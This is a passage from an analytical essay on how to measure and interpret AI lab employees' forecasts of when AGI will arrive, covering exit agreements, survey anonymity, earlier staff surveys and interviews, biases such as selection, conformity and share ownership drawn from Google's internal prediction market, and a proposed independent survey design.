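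Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He accepted that the provision should never have been in the company's documents and said he had not known about it. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release people from existing clauses unless they bound both sides.

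Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees. A forum post, *OpenAI Fallout*, noted that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the release message, and that anyone still bound by an agreement could not say so. So outsiders could not tell how many people remained bound.

The agreements did not directly stop current employees from answering a survey, but anyone who planned to leave one day had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Ordinary confidentiality duties still applied after the clauses were withdrawn.

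### Anonymity and the law

Anonymous survey answers can still be traced to individuals. Suppose a survey of Anthropic's 5,300 employees asks each person to choose from ten departments, five seniority levels, three ranges for length of service and three offices. That makes 450 combinations, averaging fewer than 12 employees each. If a quarter of the staff reply, the average combination has about three respondents, and many will have only one. A manager who saw the full data could often work out who gave which answers.

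Even careful researchers can reveal more about participants than they intend. In their interview study, Field and colleagues told participants that they would generalise any details that might identify them. Their table of participants lists one person simply as a PhD student, but the appendix attributes the same person's remarks to a PhD student at Stanford University. The student may have agreed to this, since participants could review their quotations before publication. Fear of being identified may keep lab employees from answering surveys. This is an inference, though nearly a quarter of the first-day signers of the July 2026 letter withheld their names.

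Recent whistleblower laws do little to protect staff who answer surveys. California's frontier AI law, enacted in September 2025, protects certain employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A researcher who tells a pollster that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 is not reporting a danger or a breach, and the pollster is not one of the recipients the law covers. A company policy against retaliation has the same gap if it covers only complaints about safety or misconduct.

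Lawyers may also worry about forecasts before a share offering. US securities law restricts what a company can say publicly around an offering, and its protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings. If the share price later fell, investors might cite optimistic staff forecasts in a lawsuit. This risk could well make a lab reluctant to publish a poll, but Anthropic published its survey of 1,334 employees while preparing to sell shares. The report's disclaimers may have been a response to the risk.

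### Why a lab might keep its own poll private

A lab can poll its employees far more easily than an outsider can, because it has a staff list and can give them permission to answer. But it may have good reasons to keep the result private.

One reason is that a change in staff forecasts can reveal research progress. If a lab published a monthly poll and the median forecast for AI R&D automation moved from 2031 to 2028 just after a new model finished training, competitors would learn that the model was impressive before its release. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report, but we can only infer that the same concern applies to staff polls.

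A poll can also reveal that staff disagree with the company's leaders. If a March 2025 poll of Anthropic's staff had given a median of 2032 for powerful AI, journalists would have asked why the people building the technology disagreed with the company's official forecast of early 2027 at the latest. This gives labs an obvious motive to withhold a poll, though no public evidence shows that any lab has done so for this reason.

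The third reason is that staff opinion can become evidence in a safety decision. A lab that regularly published staff forecasts would invite the kind of scrutiny METR gave Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6. If many employees thought a dangerous capability was months away, the company would have to explain why it had not already introduced stricter safeguards. Polls that matter more to such decisions are more important to publish, but publishing them is also riskier for the lab.

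### GovAI's survey: lab staff will answer outsiders

A 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, showed that lab employees will answer an outside survey. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts and received 51 replies in under two weeks, a response rate of 55%. They classed 25 respondents as staff of AGI labs, and counted Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

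The design gave people some reason to trust that their answers would stay anonymous. Respondents gave their views and their names in separate forms, and the researchers did not publish the demographic data or written comments. But the researchers chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged that the list probably favoured experts they knew. A stranger writing to randomly chosen engineers would probably get a much lower response rate.

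Survey respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey is one of the few outside studies with separate results for lab staff.

| Average agreement with the statements | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Labs should scrutinise one another's models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
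| Labs should notify a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Lab staff were more supportive of the safety practices overall than other respondents, but less keen on notifying governments. None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. The overall difference was, but the test treated all the ratings as independent, even though one person who tended to rate highly could contribute 50 of them. The evidence for an overall difference is therefore weaker than the test suggests.

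None of the 50 statements was about when AGI would arrive. The median respondent took 11 minutes, so Schuett and colleagues could probably have added a question about timelines without losing many respondents. That would have produced about 25 forecasts from lab staff a few weeks before Conjecture published the answers of its 18 employees.

### Interviews about automating AI research

Epoch AI ran a smaller, more detailed study. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. The study had funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

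Two of the eight expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions by 2029, which could automate at least half of their work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of these called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected AI to become more helpful without fully automating many tasks. All eight thought coding and debugging would drive any automation in this period, so they disagreed mainly about how soon AI would master those tasks.

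The optimists look more accurate so far. Alex Cloud's account of his work at Anthropic in July 2026 already closely matched their forecast, though he is only one researcher. Owen did not break the forecasts down by employer, so readers can't tell whether the two optimists worked at frontier labs.

Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed another five researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*. According to Field and colleagues, the interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research and to say what would then limit progress. Because the question took automation as given, the answers are little evidence of when the researchers expected it.

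### Seven lab researchers compared with nine academics

Field and colleagues' study is the most direct comparison between lab researchers and academics. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 (14%). Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations or professional contacts. Many participants had therefore already shown an interest in AI that improves itself.

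Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. All seven lab researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One academic said raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Even if the seven had been a random sample of lab staff, their agreement would prove less than it seems to. If only 65% of all lab researchers had such discussions, the chance that seven random researchers would all report them is

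0.65⁷ ≈ 5%

The true share could therefore plausibly be as low as about two-thirds. It could be even lower, because the researchers looked for people interested in the subject.

The seven disagreed about the future. One likened the moment when AI starts to improve itself rapidly to an event horizon, beyond which he could not see. Another thought the change would be much more gradual and had already begun. A third said people at the labs discussed these questions "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI", which is rare evidence that such sceptics still worked there in 2025. Academics were divided too, and one professor saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student.

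The closest thing to a dated forecast came from one of the lab researchers. He assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, and that reaching 40 hours might take five more doublings. His estimate gives

5 × 4 = 20 months

or roughly April or May 2027, counting from the interviews in August and September 2025. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was ahead of that schedule. But a model that completes week-long software tasks half the time may still fall far short of AGI, and this was one person's planning assumption.

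*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations that interviewees offered for the divide: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join a lab, lab researchers have seen progress beat expectations at first hand, and companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate. The study can't separate these causes because each person was interviewed only once. Interviewing researchers before they joined a lab and again a year later would show how much their views changed on the job.

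### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel of 339 experts, which includes key technical staff at frontier companies. At its launch, 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia.

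The researchers found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts. This need not contradict Field and colleagues. Most of the industry group did not work at a frontier lab, so extreme views among lab staff could have only a moderate effect on the group's median. If all 20 members from the five companies expected faster progress than any of the other 56, the group's median would be only as high as the forecast at about the 69th percentile of those 56.

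In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

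It is easy to misread 2050 as the median expert's forecast for AGI. For someone who held exactly these views, the overall chance by 2050 would be

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The chance of AGI would reach 60% in 2065, so it would pass 50% around 2057. This is far later than most dates lab employees have given in public. But the published result combines all the experts, with no separate AGI date for those who work at frontier labs.

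Repeated surveys also let researchers check forecasts against events. In the same round, the median expert expected the best AI system to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. A similar panel of lab employees would show whether working with unreleased models makes people's forecasts more accurate.

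### A survey that could work

An organisation independent of the labs should host a staff survey, such as a university or a forecasting institute that takes no money from them. Field proposes that CAISI, a US government centre for AI, run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with lab researchers. A government agency might get the companies to cooperate more easily. But staff might adjust their answers if they thought those answers could lead to new rules, much as Anthropic's safety survey may have encouraged reassuring answers.

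Each lab would give the host a confidential staff list, from which the host would draw a random sample of about 400 people. If everyone answered, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Since some people will not answer, the response rate matters more than a larger sample. If a share *p* of respondents expect AGI by 2030 and a share *r* of the sample responds, the share of the whole sample who expect it must lie between

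*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

Here is the range if 70% of respondents expect AGI by 2030:

| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, as in Anthropic's August 2026 survey | 19% | 92% |
| 55%, as in GovAI's survey | 39% | 83% |
| 80% | 56% | 76% |

The host should therefore survey 400 people and remind them repeatedly, instead of sending everyone a single link, and labs should let employees answer during working hours. If a lab refused to cooperate, the host could find staff through public author lists and professional profiles, but the results would cover only the people it found.

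To confirm that respondents work at the lab, the host could send single-use codes to their work addresses without recording who received which code. Respondents would answer on their own devices so that their employer could not see their answers. The form should ask for few personal details, perhaps only whether the respondent's job is technical and whether it is senior.

The most sensitive questions need stronger protection, such as a technique called randomised response. Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive later than the company's chief executive says. Each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but the host can estimate the share of people who truly agree:

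true share = 2 × (observed share of "yes") − 0.5

If 45% answer "yes", the estimated true share is 40%. The random answers roughly double the margin of error, so the method is worth using only for questions that people might otherwise refuse to answer or answer dishonestly.

The definitions need to be short and stay the same in every round. Respondents could forecast when AI will be able to do their own job, when it will automate AI research and when AGI will arrive. Half of them should give years for fixed probabilities and the other half probabilities for fixed years, because the two formats produced such different answers in AI Impacts' survey. Conjecture's staff saw a public forecast before giving their own, and respondents to this survey should not.

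The questions should also ask directly what people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to predict what the average panellist would say in 2030 about the pace of AI progress, which is not quite the same as predicting the pace itself. titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents had probably misread the question because it was long and complicated. The institute corrected the wording in its report but maintained that the main findings held. Its AGI question also asks what panellists will agree on, and the post about the results describes the standard in two ways, as beating a 90th-percentile professional and as beating the top human performance.

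The host should repeat the survey every six months and announce the questions and publication dates in advance, so that no lab could withhold an awkward result. About half the sample should be people from the previous round. Because staff turnover is high, a change in the overall median could otherwise reflect who was surveyed instead of a change in people's opinions. Each report should give every lab's response rate, separately for technical and non-technical staff. The host should also keep surveying people after they leave, to learn whether they had expected AGI sooner than the colleagues who stayed.

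## How the known biases change the picture

Until someone runs such a survey, readers of the existing evidence have to judge for themselves how much its biases matter. Some biases distort what staff appear to believe. For example, if only the most excited employees post on X, a lab's staff will look more confident than they are. Other biases shape the beliefs themselves, so even a perfect survey of staff could be poor evidence of when AGI will arrive.

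Hardly anyone has measured these effects inside an AI lab. The most useful data come from Prophit, Google's first internal prediction market. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analyses about 70,000 trades from April 2005 to September 2007. Google's questions were settled within a quarter, but it may take years to find out whether an AGI forecast was right, so the results apply to AI labs only by analogy.

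### Who takes the job

Organisations attract people who agree with their leaders, an objection to Conjecture's survey that also applies to frontier labs. At a company trying to build AGI, this makes staff forecasts earlier than those of equally well-informed outsiders. In 2023 the journalist Steven Levy reported in Wired that most of the OpenAI executives he asked did not think someone who doubted AGI was coming could work there comfortably. That was only their impression, and a lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 spoke of people at the labs who did not believe in AGI. At Meta under Yann LeCun, the same bias probably made staff forecasts later.

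In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Sacher and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap between Anthropic's staff and the US public. They think the two groups have had different experience of what AI can do. They doubt that the groups hold different theories of the labour market, because both linked the automation of their own work to unemployment in much the same way. This argument does not rule out selection, since people who already expected rapid progress could have chosen to apply to Anthropic.

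According to TecnoAndroid, 28% of surveyed Americans who had never tried AI tools expected AI to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used AI at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. By this rough measure, regular use accounts for 28 of the 68 points between non-users and staff, or about 41%. That may exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to take it up. But the staff's heavier use of better models could also explain some of the remaining 40 points.

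Beliefs about AGI may now have less influence on who joins these companies. Srugim's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק*, citing Axios, reports that Dario Amodei increasingly worries that some new employees join Anthropic mainly for the money rather than its mission. Such recruits might arrive with more ordinary forecasts, though they would also have a strong financial interest in the company's success.

### Who speaks

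Posts on X over-represent striking views, just as departing employees' essays do. Suppose that a share *p* of a lab's staff have short timelines, and that they are *k* times as likely as their colleagues to post about them. If *p* is 30% and *k* is 5, their share of the posts is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*) = (0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7) ≈ 68%

Three employees in ten would write about two-thirds of the posts. The result changes a great deal with both numbers:

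| Staff with short timelines | Their share of posts if they post half as often as others | Equally often | Twice as often | 5 times as often | 10 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 46% | 68% | 81% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% | 82% | 92% | 96% |

A reader sees only the posts and has to infer from them how many staff hold short timelines. If 68% of posts express short timelines, the true share of staff who hold them is 18% if those staff post ten times as often as their colleagues, 52% if they post twice as often, and 81% if they post half as often. Without an estimate of this ratio, *k*, a reader can't tell from the feed whether most staff hold short timelines.

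Nobody seems to have measured *k* for views about AGI, but a factor of five is plausible. The first-day signatories of the July 2026 letter all signed the same statement, but those at Meta were more than five times as likely as those at Anthropic to leave a public comment.

The ratio also depends on how much each person writes. On Prophit, one employee built a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades, and Cowgill and colleagues had to adjust for it when they studied who traded optimistically. People reading X don't adjust for an employee who posts about AGI every day.

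Prizes and open access do not guarantee a representative group either. Of the 6,425 Google employees with a Prophit account, only 1,463 ever traded. These traders were more likely than their colleagues to be programmers and to belong to email lists about investing or poker.

### Safety researchers and San Francisco

People who think AGI is very far off have little reason to make a career of controlling it, so safety researchers probably expect it earlier than other lab staff do. Safety researchers also appear in public more often, as in the OpenAI departures of 2024 and Palisade Research's filmed interviews.

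This bias probably makes staff timelines look earlier than they are, but its size is unknown because no lab has published separate forecasts for its safety and capability teams. Individual cases don't settle the question. Alex Irpan's median forecast for AGI was still 2045 in January 2024, and by that August he was working on safety at Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training and was among the most alarmed employees of 2026.

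San Francisco's social circles may push in the same direction, if Andrej Karpathy's joke about AI house parties has any truth in it. Some of these connections are old. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that many of the people he looked up to at maths camp now work at OpenAI. Old acquaintances who give similar dates may have reached them separately or through years of talking to one another.

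In Google's data, friendship did not strongly predict similar bets, but turning to each other for advice at work did. If the same is true at AI labs, working on the same project may align people's forecasts more than socializing does.

### Leaders and colleagues

Sitting close together mattered even more. Cowgill and colleagues estimated that a colleague's bet on an outcome made an employee sitting ten feet away 12% to 20% more likely to bet on it too. The effect faded with distance, and Eric Zitzewitz told The Dartmouth (2008) that being only 100 feet away was like being in a different city. People on different floors of the same building were no more alike than people in different cities.

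Sitting together probably influenced how Google's US employees bet. They changed offices about every 90 days, and their bets resembled those of current neighbours and of people they had sat near three months earlier, but not those of people they would sit near three months later. If the similarity had arisen because like-minded people were seated together, future neighbours should have agreed as well.

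Many of the Google bets were on subjects outside people's main jobs, so employees may have picked up opinions in passing. Staff at an AI lab have probably thought harder about AGI, which should make them less easily swayed. But they also hear about it far more often, from people with power over their careers.

Fortune (2025) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team they would have a bunker to protect them once AGI arrived, and that going into it was "going to be optional". A researcher who thought AGI was 30 years away might have found it awkward to say so in that meeting. But by mid-2023 Sutskever was losing faith that OpenAI could keep up its technical progress, according to sources in an Atlantic article excerpted by Slashdot. Staff who became confident because of his bunker remarks may have been more certain than he was.

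Conformity pulls staff forecasts towards their colleagues' views. This usually makes forecasts earlier at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it probably made them later at Meta until the hiring of 2025.

### Shares and loyalty

Employees who own shares in a lab gain if investors believe that AGI is near. They may deliberately exaggerate how near it is, but they may also find it easier to believe something that would make them rich. Loyalty can have the same effect on employees who own no shares, since AGI would mean that their team had succeeded.

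On Prophit, outcomes that were good for Google traded about 10 percentage points too high. The error was largest in markets with only two outcomes, where the better outcome for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time. This optimism appeared only in questions about things employees controlled, such as finishing a project or opening an office, and not in questions about demand for products or outside events. Many lab employees are trying to build AGI, so questions about when it will arrive resemble those on which Google's staff were too optimistic.

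Errors of these sizes can change a date a little or a lot. Suppose an employee gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within four years, and that the chance is the same in each year until it arrives. If the correct probability is *q*, the median forecast should be

4 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *q*) years away

Subtracting 10 points from *q* lowers it to 40% and moves the median from 4 years away to 5.4. Subtracting 26 points, as in the two-outcome markets, moves the median to about 10 years away.

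Applying either correction automatically would be a mistake. Julian Schrittwieser's forecast of models that could work for a full day came true early by METR's measure, so at least some lab employees have not been too optimistic about near-term progress. The biases of Google's traders also shrank as they gained experience. Lab staff get similar practice from short-range forecasts about new models, though not from forecasts of AGI itself.

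The share price affected optimism at Google too. After a day when Google's shares returned 2 percentage points more, the bias was 4.4 points larger, but the effect disappeared a day later. Because the effect was so brief, it looks more like the result of a good mood than of calculated self-interest.

Paying staff in shares may also attract optimists. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, cite research suggesting that optimistic employees can be cheaper to pay. Someone who expects a company's shares to rise sharply will accept less salary in exchange for them. A lab that pays this way could therefore end up with many staff who expect AGI soon, even if owning shares changed nobody's mind.

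In the same paper, people working on a project and their friends bet on it more optimistically than others did, but no more profitably. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made better bets. If AI labs are similar, an experienced engineer on a neighbouring team may be a better guide than the people who built the newest model.

### Whom journalists quote

Reporters need sources who are willing to talk and have something new to say, and an employee who expects steady progress for 30 years is unlikely to meet either requirement. As a result, press coverage usually makes staff look more convinced that AGI is near than they are. It can also have the opposite effect, as in November 2024, when disappointed insiders were the sources for stories about models hitting a wall.

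Even reporting based on many interviews can give readers a narrow impression of what staff believe. The Atlantic's article drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. Slashdot's excerpt includes one researcher's remark that "a group of people", Sutskever among them, believed AGI would "bring about a rapture". The researcher seems to be describing the group from outside, so the remark is also evidence that some colleagues did not share its belief. A reader who remembers only the word "rapture" could easily conclude that the whole company thought this way.

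### Softened views and silence

Other pressures make staff timelines look later than they are. An employee who privately expects AGI in 2028 may tell a reporter "sometime in the 2030s" to avoid sounding like a crank. Coxon described senior people at the labs softening their language like this, but his account is only testimony, and no study seems to have compared what lab staff say publicly with what they say anonymously. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 may also have made timelines look later, because its wording encouraged reassuring answers.

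Google's prediction markets give a rough idea of how large the bias toward middle outcomes could be. In markets with five ranked outcomes, the middle one traded at 30% but happened only about 18% of the time, so traders gave too little weight to outcomes nearer the extremes, even though accurate bets could win prizes. An employee with the same habit would underestimate both the chance of AGI within two years and the chance that it won't arrive this century.

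Silence can also distort the picture in either direction. Alarmed employees had reason to keep quiet when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened their equity, and reports of firings may have had the same effect in 2026. Many of them presumably expect AGI soon, so their silence makes staff timelines look longer than they are. Employees who doubt that AGI is near also have reasons to keep quiet, particularly at a company about to sell shares, and their silence makes timelines look shorter. Speaking openly can be risky, as it was for the xAI engineer who resigned over his ranking of Grok 3.

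Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention a related idea from economics, that bad news doesn't travel up hierarchies because people think bosses punish those who bring it. But they also describe a case in which bad news reached Google's leaders. For six quarters Google failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees on Prophit bet heavily that it would keep failing. One of Google's senior executives told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans for the role and filled it that quarter. Those employees were willing to contradict their leaders when a bet gave them a simple way to do it, and lab staff who doubt an official AGI date might do the same in an anonymous poll.

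### When sources agree

Many sources with the same bias can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose that each employee's forecast has a personal error of typically 6 years, which differs from person to person, and that all of them share an error of typically 4 years because they work in the same place and hear the same arguments. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is

√(4² + 6²/*n*)

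The typical error is 7.2 years for one person's forecast, 4.2 for the average of 25 people and 4.0 for the average of a thousand. Averaging removes the personal errors but leaves the shared one, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first couple of dozen people. A thousand answers are hardly better than 25 for learning when AGI will arrive, though they are still far better for learning what the staff believe.

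Some people also appear several times in the public record. Daniel Kokotajlo appears as a participant in a published discussion, a source for The New York Times, a co-author of *AI 2027* and a witness in New York. All four sources reflect the opinion of one person, which changed over time. Sutskever's remark about the bunker appears in both Fortune and Slashdot but is still only one piece of evidence.

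Agreement is more informative when people have different biases. If a researcher who joined Meta because she shared LeCun's doubts, an Anthropic engineer and an academic with no shares all named 2031, a single bias could not easily explain all three answers.

### Comparisons that would help

Comparing junior with senior staff would show whether experience makes people more cautious. It may do so among Claude users. The New Indian Express reports that those with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. But senior people also do different tasks, so a lab should ask everyone about the same job. It should also account for share ownership and access to unreleased results, since senior staff may have more of both.

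The mix of junior and senior staff also matters for trends. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of the company's hiring. If junior staff have shorter timelines, the company's median forecast could move later without anyone changing their mind.

Technical and non-technical employees at the same lab hear from the same leaders and may own similar shares, but researchers know more about how training is going. If researchers gave much earlier dates for AGI than non-technical staff did, that would suggest they had learned something from their work, although they might just be too optimistic about their own projects. Similar dates would point to selection or conformity. The comparison no longer separates people who use AI from people who don't, since Wilmers and colleagues found that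 Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Anthropic's August 2026 survey covered every department, so the company could publish this comparison without surveying anyone again.

The most revealing comparison would follow the same people over time. A lab would ask new hires for a forecast in their first week and again two years later. Early dates in the first week would be evidence of selection. A later change could come from experience or conformity, but it could also come from news that everyone has seen, so the study would need a comparison group. People who received an offer from the lab and went elsewhere would be a good choice. Suppose the employees' median moved from 2034 to 2031 and the other group's from 2034 to 2032. The effect of working at the lab would be

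(2031 − 2034) − (2032 − 2034) = −1 year

so the job would have brought the forecast forward by one year. The researchers would have to keep questioning people who left, or departures could look like changes of opinion. At Google, new hires were more optimistic than long-serving staff, but that comparison alone can't show whether people became more realistic or the optimists quit. Anthropic could probably run such a study, since Wilmers and colleagues already track the output of the same employees over time.

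Shareholdings are harder to study because so many lab employees own shares. Those who own most also tend to have joined earliest, perhaps because they believed in AGI before others did. A fairer comparison would be between people who joined just before and just after a jump in the company's valuation, because they chose the job at nearly the same time but stand to gain very different amounts. Researchers could also ask employees for forecasts before and after they sell their shares. Zitzewitz lists a working paper with Cowgill that uses employee-level evidence on equity pay at Google, so companies can supply the necessary data under the right conditions.
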